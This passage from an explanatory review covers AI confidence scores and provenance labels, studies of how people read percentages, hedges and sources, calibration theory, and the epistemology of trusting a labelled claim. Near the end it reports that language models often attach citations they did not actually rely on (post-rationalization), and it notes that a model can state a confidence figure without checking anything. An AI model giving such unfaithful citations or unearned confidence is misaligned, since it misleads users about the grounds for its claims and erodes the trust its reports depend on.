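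He and Yu tested a partial implementation on 24 cases they wrote themselves. In 19, the assistant was about to make an unsafe statement, and in the other five it should have been allowed to answer. A rule that trusted everything in memory let through all 19 unsafe statements, and a rule that checked only a source tag let through 18. The full set of rules blocked 17, replaced the other two with a notice that the records conflicted, and allowed all five legitimate answers.

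This result shows that the software applied its rules correctly to these cases. It is not an error rate for a working assistant, because the test involved no language model and the cases already listed each claim's sources. Extracting claims from ordinary sentences, which He and Yu acknowledge as a weak point, could introduce errors that the test can't detect. The source-tag rule was also a weak baseline, since most of the unsafe cases involved shared origins, expiry dates, later corrections or other details that it didn't check.

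### Stale labels and withdrawn sources

A label can become wrong while its source remains genuine. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on memory shared between AI agents, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic and traceable after someone cancels the booking. A stored claim therefore needs a record of when it applies as well as where it came from. "The bridge is closed for repairs" might be valid only until Friday, while the year the bridge opened needs no expiry date. If a newer claim replaces an older one, He and Yu's system uses the newer one to answer questions about the present and keeps the older one as history.

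When a source is withdrawn, He and Yu's system records the withdrawal without deleting the history, then checks every claim that depends on the source, directly or through other claims. A claim keeps its support if at least one complete set of sources for it remains. Suppose a newspaper and a shipping log each support the claim "the bridge opened in 1932", and the system requires only one source. If the newspaper turns out to be a forgery, the log still supports the claim. "The bridge is more than 90 years old", which the system calculated from that date, also keeps its support. If the log also turns out to be unreliable, both claims lose their support, though neither has been shown to be false.

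A numerical score needs more than this check. Suppose the system started with even odds that the bridge opened in 1932, and that each source independently multiplied the odds by five. With both sources, the odds are 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%, so the claim is labeled "established" under a 95% threshold. Without the newspaper, the odds are 5 to 1, or about 83%. The claim still has support but should lose its label, and the system should recalculate every score that used the 96%.

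A database can correct the scores that relied on a faulty source only if it stored how each score depended on its sources. Even then, the correction won't reach reports that people have already downloaded. A model that has trained on a claim from that source may keep repeating it, because deleting the database entry doesn't change what the model learned.

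## How do people read confidence scores and labels?

An accurate confidence score can still mislead readers. They have to understand what the score refers to, then use it to trust right answers more than wrong ones.

### Four readings of "85% confident"

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. In the interviews, held in March 2025, participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, with a percentage or a label such as "high confidence" below the answer. They agreed that they wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood the figure in at least four ways, and several switched between meanings during their interview.

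Suppose "85% confident" appears below an answer that makes ten claims.

| Reading | What it implies about the ten claims |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | There is an 85% chance that all ten are true |
| 85% of the answer is right | One or two of them are false |
| The answer agrees with its source | They match the source, which may itself be wrong |
| The AI has already checked the answer | The reader doesn't need to check them |

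The last reading is the riskiest, because a model can write "85%" without checking anything. One participant said that a very confident answer meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check it herself.

A sample of eight young people can show that these readings exist, but not how common they are. Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what a score stands for and how the system calculated it. Like the definitions of phrases in intelligence reports, such explanations would help only the people who read them.

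A May 2025 survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common, although 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. These answers are self-reported, so people may check less often than they say.

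### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbot answers come without a score, so readers have to judge confidence from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured how well readers do this.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers recorded each model's token-probability score but hid it from participants. They showed participants the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. Across two experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers.

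In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. The hidden scores had an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The participants' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. They were also less well calibrated than the hidden scores, and mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions. On those questions, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the others.

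The study may exaggerate how much people overestimate chatbots in ordinary use. To cover the full range of model confidence, the researchers included many questions that the models found difficult, and the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected the models to be as accurate as usual would therefore look overconfident in them. This doesn't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on people's general level of trust.

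In the second experiment, the models began their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as intended. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

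The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the hidden score by keeping only the responses where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" with a low score. Both calibration and discrimination improved. But this was a simulation using existing responses, and nobody tested new participants who saw only matched wording.

Judging the AI better also didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could replace the model's answer with their own. Their replacements were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't improve their final accuracy either.

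### One screenshot, 5,151 readers

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in June 2025, with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. The answer appeared alone or with one of five indicators: a confidence label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree". Each indicator that expressed confidence had a high and a low version (85% and 30% for the percentage).

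People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers with a high-confidence indicator averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence indicator averaged 3.62. Correctness made about the same difference in this group, with correct answers averaging 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Some of the errors were serious. For example, one wrong answer gave a maximum daily dose for a drug at about three times the correct amount.

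The type of indicator also had little effect. Labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, but none of the five indicators differed significantly from showing the answer alone. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, indicator type no longer affected trust. Trust then depended mostly on correctness. It rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by an average of 1.42 after a wrong one.

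Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust still fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be safer because people judge a confident error harshly. But high confidence had also raised initial trust, so trust had further to fall.

The experiment shows that indicators can influence people a little, but it doesn't show whether accurate indicators help. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so a high-confidence indicator was no more likely to appear on a right answer than on a wrong one. The design also favoured plain source icons, because every other indicator had a low-confidence version that warned some readers.

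### Less trust or better selection?

A warning improves people's choices only if it reduces their acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones. If it makes them reject both equally often, it only reduces trust. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

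*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured both effects with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI chooses a matching one that the person cannot see. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges and asked whether they would accept the AI's choice, which was right only 36% of the time. Each person saw one version of the AI's messages.

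| What participants saw | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong choices | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

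The description improved selection because people could compare it with the instruction. Adding hedges to wrong choices improved selection further, but the researchers used the right answers to decide where to put the hedges, and a real system wouldn't have those answers.

Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong choices and 13 right ones. With these hedges, people accepted somewhat fewer wrong choices but many fewer right ones than with the description alone. These differences were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that the hedges did harm. There was little reason to expect the hedges to help, because the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on these choices, which means it separated right from wrong no better than chance.

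Poorly placed hedges that make people distrust an AI in general do more harm when most of its answers are right. A decision is good here if the person accepts a right choice or doesn't accept a wrong one. In this study, people made good decisions about 56% of the time with the description alone and 54% with the model's hedges added. If acceptance rates stayed the same but the AI were right 90% of the time, the figures would be 75% and 59%.

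### Learning from feedback

People can correct a miscalibrated score themselves if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer as to which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the outcome. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and each participant completed 50 trials with one version of it.

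| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With the reversed scale, higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong. In this group, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, defined as accuracy of 60% or lower over the last 20 trials. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% failed.

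Li and Steyvers describe the learning with the same formula as Platt scaling. Here, the formula converts the AI's stated confidence into the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. The multiplier, w, is the participant's sensitivity to the AI's confidence, and the added number, b, is the participant's general trust in the AI. After each trial, the participant adjusts w and b according to how far the estimate was from the outcome.

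With the overconfident AI, the estimate of b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. Participants would therefore have read a stated 60% as about a 70% chance of being right at first, and about 32% later. They would have read a stated 80% as about 80% at first, and 88% later.

The task was unusually easy to learn because the AI's scores separated right and wrong answers so well. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Language models' scores rarely separate right and wrong answers nearly this well.

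People also get much less feedback in ordinary use. They often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell immediately whether the reply is right. They may never discover that a date in an essay was wrong, and bad advice about a plant may take weeks to show. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or missing.

The feedback people get can also mislead them. Suppose an assistant marks 100 answers "90%" and 30 of them are wrong. A user who checks only answers with low scores won't find those errors and may conclude that the 90% score is accurate. Even a user who checks carefully may have to relearn how reliable the scores are when the developer changes the model.

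### Numbers, words and sources

Most of Warren's interview participants preferred percentages because they seemed more exact than labels, although some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. In the experiment, initial trust was lowest with percentages, which may have been appropriate because many of the answers were wrong.

Probabilities also don't reliably improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared them with other kinds of help, using 20 people per condition. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each option got 60.5% right, which was not significantly better than people who saw only its answer.

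The researchers also used logic questions from the law school entrance exam, chosen so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly.

| What participants saw | Correct final answers | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
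| Answer with an AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the people who saw the AI's explanations scored above 60%, the accuracy they would have had by always following the AI. They improved at both accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones. The paper reports identical test statistics for final accuracy and for correcting errors, so at least one is probably a mistake, but the gain in accuracy is large.

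Explanations didn't help on the visual puzzles. In a separate study with 27 people, adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The difference is probably because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the text on the screen. The precise description in the puzzle experiment also gave people something to check. An explanation of a trivia answer often adds only more facts the reader doesn't know.

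Sources also give readers something to check, if they open them. Warren's interview participants valued sources as proof but admitted they might skip them when in a hurry, and some had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Participants liked designs that quoted the relevant passage, which saves readers from searching a whole page. The experiment showed source icons in a static screenshot, so it measured only how people reacted to seeing them and couldn't test the value of reading a source.

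Warren and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Checking the sources improved their decisions about when to rely on the AI, but they still accepted some wrong answers.

Words are the most natural way for a chatbot to express doubt, and Steyvers and colleagues showed that even a short phrase changes how much people trust an answer. But Kent found that people interpret the same phrase differently. The evidence favours giving readers something they can check and using a number or phrase mainly to show where checking matters most. One interview participant saw scores this way, as a guide to "how much research I should put in myself".

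### Paid experiments and a live tournament

Most participants in these experiments were paid members of online panels answering questions they hadn't chosen. Little depended on their answers. Li and Steyvers paid a bonus of one cent for each correct judgement, and no participant had to take a medicine at the dose shown. People might study a label more closely if it concerned their own health, or stop noticing it after seeing it every day for a year.

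The researchers also invented the interfaces and often chose material on which the AI made many more errors than users would normally expect, so the exact effect sizes are unlikely to carry over to ordinary use. The finding that wording can change trust without improving judgement is more convincing because it appears in quite different tasks.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied more motivated users, 23 experienced trivia players who competed in live tournaments with 16 AI systems. On some questions, each team first answered alone, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time alone and 81.7% after seeing the AIs' answers.

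Confidence scores seem to have contributed little to this improvement. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. Teams cited agreement between AIs for 54.8% of these decisions, their own knowledge for 35.0% and confidence scores for only 2.2%. Decisions based on confidence were right 52.3% of the time. Players may have used the scores without mentioning them.

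Scores from different systems were hard to compare. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept its answer.

Over the rounds, teams became better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. During the tournament, they could repeatedly see which systems had been right, which is similar to the feedback in Li and Steyvers's experiment. But the questions changed between rounds and there was no control group, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

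An AI's agreement could also mislead the players. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

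## Does a calibrated label justify believing the claim?

The trivia players learned over several rounds which AIs to trust. Such a track record shows how often a system's claims are true. But calibration is a property of a set of claims, while justification concerns the grounds for believing a particular one.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 claims about bridges, of which 700 are true. A clerk knows this and stamps "70%" on every claim without reading any of them. The labels are perfectly calibrated, like System B's, but the clerk has seen no evidence about when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened.

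The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered using calibration to evaluate degrees of belief, but rejected the idea in 1986 because of a case like the clerk's. Dunn's *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* reports that Teddy Seidenfeld had noted the problem a year earlier.

The clerk's 70% is sensible for someone who knows only the overall share, but it stops being sensible if the clerk ignores better evidence. Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, describes a forecaster in a city where it rains on 20% of days, who announces "20%" every morning without looking at the weather data. If strong evidence of rain arrives on Wednesday and she still says 20%, that forecast is no longer justified, although her long-run record stays perfectly calibrated.

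### Calibration without knowing the weather

The clerk and the forecaster each know a long-run share. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing one. A forecaster can use a method that chooses forecasts partly at random and guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) explains the result as a game. Each day, a forecaster announces a probability of rain and an opponent, the "rainmaker", decides whether it rains. The rainmaker can remember every past forecast and may be trying to make the forecaster look bad.

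A forecaster who follows a fixed rule will lose this game because the rainmaker can work out each forecast in advance. The rainmaker then makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Oakes with the general result that no fixed rule can be calibrated on every possible sequence. Randomizing the forecast prevents this because the rainmaker has to choose the weather without knowing the forecast. A little randomness is enough, and in one version of Foster and Vohra's method the forecaster only rounds an ordinary forecast slightly up or down at random.

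Hart measures the forecaster's error with the same formula as the expected calibration error (ECE), using one bin for each forecast value. His proof starts with an easier case, in which the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy and so can calculate each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. Rounding adds at most 5 percentage points of error. Over enough days, luck adds at most another 5 on average, so the total is at most 10.

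The real forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy. Hart gets around this with the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and which applies to games with a finite number of moves in which both players may randomize. Under the theorem, if every strategy of the opponent has some reply that does well enough, a single strategy does equally well against all of them. This doesn't follow from logic alone, since every lock can have a key without there being a master key. In this game, a single forecasting strategy keeps the expected error within 10 points against any rainmaker.

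Hart also shows that achieving an expected error of at most 1/N requires no more than N³ days, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.10 and a million for 0.01. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but doesn't construct one, though other researchers have. Hart recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

A long calibrated record therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster understands the weather. Hart also mentions that, for any forecaster, there is a procedure guaranteed to beat that forecaster's Brier score by the amount of their miscalibration. In Murphy's formula, anyone can eliminate the miscalibration part of the score without expertise. Resolution, the part that rewards separating rainy days from dry ones, still requires information about the weather.

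The theorem assumes that the forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. A language model that labels a thousand historical claims in one go gets no verdicts along the way, so it can't use this method. If its labels are calibrated, its training or a later correction must have made them so. A developer who keeps adjusting scores as verdicts arrive is closer to Foster and Vohra's forecaster.

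### The reliabilist reply

Someone who reads 31 degrees on a good thermometer can reasonably believe that it is 31 degrees without knowing how the thermometer works. Reliabilism, which Goldman set out in 1979, generalizes this idea. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Wishful thinking does not justify beliefs because it is not reliable in this sense. On this view, a reliable AI system could justify a belief even if neither the system nor its user could give reasons for it.

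The clerk's stamp is more like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room that averages 20 degrees. To rule it out as a justification for belief, reliabilists need to say what reliability means for degrees of belief, which aren't themselves true or false.

One option is to measure a process's reliability by its average Brier score. Dunn argues against this using an example with three ways of identifying birds. The miscalibration column is calculated from his figures.

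| What the process does | Share of birds correctly identified | Brier score | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a blue patch, gives 95% to "blue jay" | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Sees a red patch, gives 70% to "cardinal" | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Sees a blue patch, gives 60% to "blue jay" | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

Red patches are often berries, so 70% is the best possible figure for a process whose only evidence is a red patch. The process in the last row has good evidence and uses it poorly, yet it gets a better Brier score than the cardinal process. Dunn concludes that reliability should mean calibration, which ranks the cardinal process higher, as it should.

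Dunn replies that we should also count the claims a process would have labelled in similar circumstances. He imagines a professor who lies to every odd-numbered student who asks him a question and tells the truth to the others. A student who always happens to be even-numbered hears only true answers, but asking this professor is still an unreliable way to learn. Similarly, if the next delivery to the archive could easily have contained 40% true claims, the clerk's stamp was calibrated by luck.

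A 70% score can ignore relevant evidence even when its calibration isn't luck. Dunn considers 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a broken finger. One diagnostic process gives every patient a 70% chance of a break. Another also takes pain into account. It gives 50% to the 50 patients with little pain, 25 of whom have a break, and 90% to the 50 with severe pain, 45 of whom have a break. If 70% is a stable rate for swollen fingers, Dunn counts both processes as perfectly reliable. Yet a doctor who knows that a patient is in severe pain and still says 70% is ignoring that evidence.

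Tang therefore adds an evidence requirement to reliabilism, building on William Alston's view that a belief is justified if it rests on grounds that make it very likely to be true. A score should then be judged by how often such claims are true given the grounds it rests on. A score of 70% is justified for someone who can see only the swelling, but not for someone who also knows about the pain. This seems to be the best version of the reply, because it accommodates the thermometer example and explains what is wrong in the clerk's case.

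A track record can justify a reader's confidence in a claim. Tang describes a man called Jack who knowingly says something true 60% of the time and something false the rest. A listener who knows only this is justified in being 60% confident of whatever Jack asserts. Jack knows whether each statement is true, so the right degree of confidence is different for him. An AI label's track record can justify its reader's confidence in the same way, whatever grounds the system had.

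### Which claims count as similar?

A track record always describes a group of claims, and one claim belongs to many groups. Suppose a system assigns 90% confidence to the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and a reviewer has checked 1,000 other claims that the system also rated at 90%.

| Group of checked claims scored at 90% | True | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
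| Historical dates | 240 of 300 | 80% |
| Claims about Australia | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Dates in Australian history | 3 of 4 | 75% |

The bridge claim belongs to all four groups, and each gives a different figure, which is the reference-class problem. Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve it, because four claims are too few to give a reliable figure. Narrowing further would eventually leave only the bridge claim, and the share of true claims would then be either 0% or 100%. Multicalibration can calibrate the scores for several groups at once, but only for groups that someone has specified.

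Dunn's nearby circumstances don't settle the matter either. He would keep lasting regularities fixed and let accidents vary, but he admits this is vague. It is especially vague for a language model, because a change of prompt or a new group of users might count as either a nearby circumstance or a different process. Tang's approach gives better guidance. A reader should prefer the group that reflects everything relevant they know about the claim, though they may have too few checked examples to estimate what share of the claims in that group are true.

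A forecaster's confidence in its own calibration can't fill that gap. In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the rules of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, both over all days and over any subset of days that a rule picks out using only past information. But by Oakes's result, every fixed forecasting method would fail on some sequence of outcomes, so the forecaster is certain of something that could turn out to be false. A system's probabilities therefore still need to be checked against actual outcomes, even when they are consistent with one another.

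### Worse data, more confidence

A high score can also come from very little evidence. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, found a case of this in the methods operators use to decide whether two satellites might collide.

In their model, the satellites collide if the distance between them at closest approach is less than their combined size, R. Tracking data give an estimate of their relative position with a typical error of S. The calculated chance of a collision is highest when the estimate shows the satellites heading straight for each other. If the errors are the same in every relevant direction, that maximum is

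P = 1 − exp(−R² / 2S²)

| Typical error | Highest possible chance of "collision" | Lowest possible chance of "no collision" |
|---|---|---|
| Half the combined size | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| Equal to the combined size | 39.3% | 60.7% |
| Twice the combined size | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| Ten times the combined size | 0.5% | 99.5% |

If the error is ten times the satellites' combined size, an operator will therefore be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. Ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are a few metres across and the errors are usually hundreds of metres.

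The arithmetic is correct. As the data get worse, the probability spreads over a larger area of possible positions, while the area that would mean a collision stays the same size. The calculated probability of a collision therefore falls, and the probability of no collision rises because the two must add up to 100%. The satellites would be safer if poor thruster control were really scattering them at random, but bad tracking data don't change where they are.

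Operators know that they can't take the calculated collision probability literally. A NASA team treats any probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91% of head-on collisions when the error is ten times the objects' combined size, and 65% when it is 20 times. Once the error exceeds about 34 times that size, the calculated probability can never reach 0.044%, so the threshold would catch none.

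Their false confidence theorem says that the problem is general. Suppose θ is the true value of a continuous quantity and a method turns data into an ordinary probability distribution over its possible values. Then for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set of values A that leaves out θ, yet

Pr(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p

Some false statement will almost always get a high probability. If a region around the true value is small enough, the method will rarely give it a probability above α. The statement that the true value lies outside this region is false, but the method will almost always give it a probability of at least 1 − α.

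Many statisticians were unimpressed by the theorem because it is easy to contrive a false statement of this kind. Martin, who helped prove the theorem, grants in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) that it shows only that such statements exist. He then shows that the problem affects, roughly, claims that a value lies outside a convex region, such as a disc. "No collision" is such a claim, so the satellite case isn't contrived.

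Balch and colleagues conclude that probabilities are the wrong tool for this kind of uncertainty. They prefer measures that, like those of Dempster-Shafer theory, can give little support to both "collision" and "no collision". Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, think it is enough to calculate the probability differently. In their example, two satellites collide if they are less than 2 units apart, and their true distance is 1.99. If the measured distance is 5, with an error of 2.5, the standard method gives "no collision" a probability of about 95%, while theirs gives it 78%. If the measurement were repeated many times, their method would give "no collision" more than 95% only about 5% of the time for these satellites, however noisy the data.

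The standard 99.5% may still be calibrated. If only five in every 1,000 such encounters end in a collision, it exactly matches the frequency of safe passes. But the five pairs that collide get the same figure as the other 995. Balch and colleagues ask how a method performs for satellites that are on a collision course. Calibration over all encounters doesn't measure this.

Labels on ordinary claims can have the same fault. Suppose a system's only information about a minor bridge is that it opened in the twentieth century, so it spreads its probability evenly over 100 years. It will assign 99% to "the bridge did not open in 1932", even if that was the year. As with lottery tickets, the claim would pass a 95% threshold for "established" even though the system has no evidence against 1932 in particular.

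### Does the model have a degree of belief?

When an engineer says she is 90% sure, she reports a degree of belief, and a listener can rely on her judgement. A listener can rely on a model's "90%" in the same way only if the model also has degrees of belief.

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers say they want honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if the model has confidence of its own to report. If models have no degrees of belief, these attributions are all false.

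Keeling and Street set aside models' self-reports, because a system trained to imitate human language might produce them whether or not they were true. They look instead at what behaviour degrees of belief could explain. For example, a model can find its way around a space described in text and then describe the layout. This might be because it has beliefs of varying strength about the space, or because it has learned statistical patterns in language that work equally well.

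Probes that use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true provide some further evidence. But Keeling and Street point out that the information these probes detect needn't work like a belief. If a model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could detect those desires instead. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

Kumaran and colleagues later found a signal inside Gemma that influences its stated confidence, which makes the stated confidence harder to dismiss as meaningless. However, Keeling and Street use "credence" for a state that, together with preferences, helps explain what an agent does. The earlier experiments with programming contracts and with penalties for wrong answers gave conflicting results on whether a model's confidence helps explain its actions in this way.

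Whether a model has degrees of belief matters less to a reliabilist, since a thermometer can be reliable without having beliefs about the temperature. But if a model has no degrees of belief, its "90%" isn't testimony, and a reader needs the model's track record, or knowledge of how it works, to give the number any weight.

### A source that supports and a source the model used

Many systems attach a citation to a claim, but the cited document may not be the model's grounds for making it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on the document. A model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

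That is their highest figure, and it doesn't mean that 57% of the citations were wrong. Suppose a model remembers from training that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, then finds and cites a newspaper report of the ceremony. The citation is correct but unfaithful, because the model didn't get the date from the report. A reader who opens the report still has good evidence for the date.

When a model recalls a date from memory but cites a newspaper next to "90%", a reader who doesn't open the newspaper will probably assume that the figure reflects it. The figure reflects the model's memory, which may be much less reliable for the next date the model is asked about. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people, between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief because of those reasons. Someone who guesses the right verdict in a trial and later reads the evidence had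 no justification at the time of the guess.

### Two proposals from 2026

If a score can't show what supports a claim, a system could record the support separately. The Knowledge Layer Model uses the gap between declared and grounded confidence for this, but both are still scores. Two papers from 2026 go further in separating the support from the score.

Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledization*, start by asking whether a system's observations could ever settle the claim. Suppose x and x′ are two possible states of the world that would produce the same observations with the same probabilities. A claim c is admissible only if

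c(x) = c(x′) for every such pair

A single photograph may not show whether a car is small and nearby or large and further away. Without a range measurement, no claim about the car's distance is admissible, however high the model's confidence score is. The distance might still be inferred from other information, such as a stored map, but then the record must name the map as the source.

For each admissible claim, the design records how strongly the actual observations support it, what other sources add, and which source gets the credit. None of these entries can replace another, and confidence can't replace any of them. The final verdict is "certified", "rejected" or "unresolved", so the system doesn't treat a claim it can't settle as false.

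A separate entry for support would help with the satellites. Noisy tracking data can still distinguish a collision course from a safe one given enough measurements, so "no collision" is admissible. But one poor measurement supports it only weakly, and the separate entry could show that next to the 99.5%.

Jiao and colleagues got the expected behaviour in controlled tests, where they knew which claims the observations could settle. The system has to match each claim to the things it is about and to the relevant evidence. In more realistic tests, it did this exactly right only 17.3% of the time. The researchers say these tests mark the limits of the design and don't show that it works in practice.

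In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) ask when a system may rely on a message and act on it. In their example, an AI agent checks a woman's passport application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The recorded check is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. More confidence in the check wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover her edit.

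In one framework, there can be support for a claim, for its negation, for both, or for neither. The system may present a claim as reliable only if accepted knowledge of the subject, the sources, and the messages available to the model at that moment all support the claim and not its negation. A source must also support that specific claim. Acting on the claim also requires current evidence and permission. If the system can't tell which of several situations it is in, a safe rule lets it act only when the action would be acceptable in all of them.

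None of these conditions is a probability, which makes the approach appealing but also weakens it. Software can check each step of a passport renewal because the rules can be written down in full, but no such rules exist for deciding why an empire fell or whether a new drug works. Alglave and Cousot say that the application's developers have to supply the accepted knowledge and the links between sources and claims. If the developers make mistakes in either, the software can follow every rule and still approve a false claim. A reader would also need to know how often approved claims turn out to be true.

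### Reading "90%, established"

Suppose an AI system labels the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 as "90%, established". A reader's view of justification and their other knowledge determine what they can infer from that label.

| What the reader has | Calibration alone | Reliabilism | Evidence-based view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known track record | About 90% of such claims are true | 90% confidence is justified if the record is stable | 90% confidence is justified unless the reader has further evidence |
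| No track record | Nothing | Confidence may be justified, but the reader can't tell | The label gives little reason to believe the claim |
| Evidence to inspect | The same as without the evidence | It depends on how reliably the reader judges evidence | The evidence decides |

When the reader knows the record, the views nearly agree, because the record is itself evidence, as it was with Jack. It supports 90% confidence in the date, which falls short of accepting the date as a fact. The record should also cover the score and status together. If claims scored at 90% are true 90% of the time, but those also marked "established" are true 97% of the time, the reader should use 97% for a claim with both.

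Reliabilism implies that a belief based on a reliable label can be justified even if the believer has no record of the label's accuracy, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of a person who has reliable clairvoyant powers but no evidence of having them. The person's beliefs come from a reliable process, yet they seem unjustified. Someone who trusts an untested label is in much the same position. They could use results for other models, but those vary widely with the difficulty of the questions. The label "established" doesn't help either until someone has tested what it means. People who take such a label as proof that the AI has checked the claim are relying on an assumption of their own.

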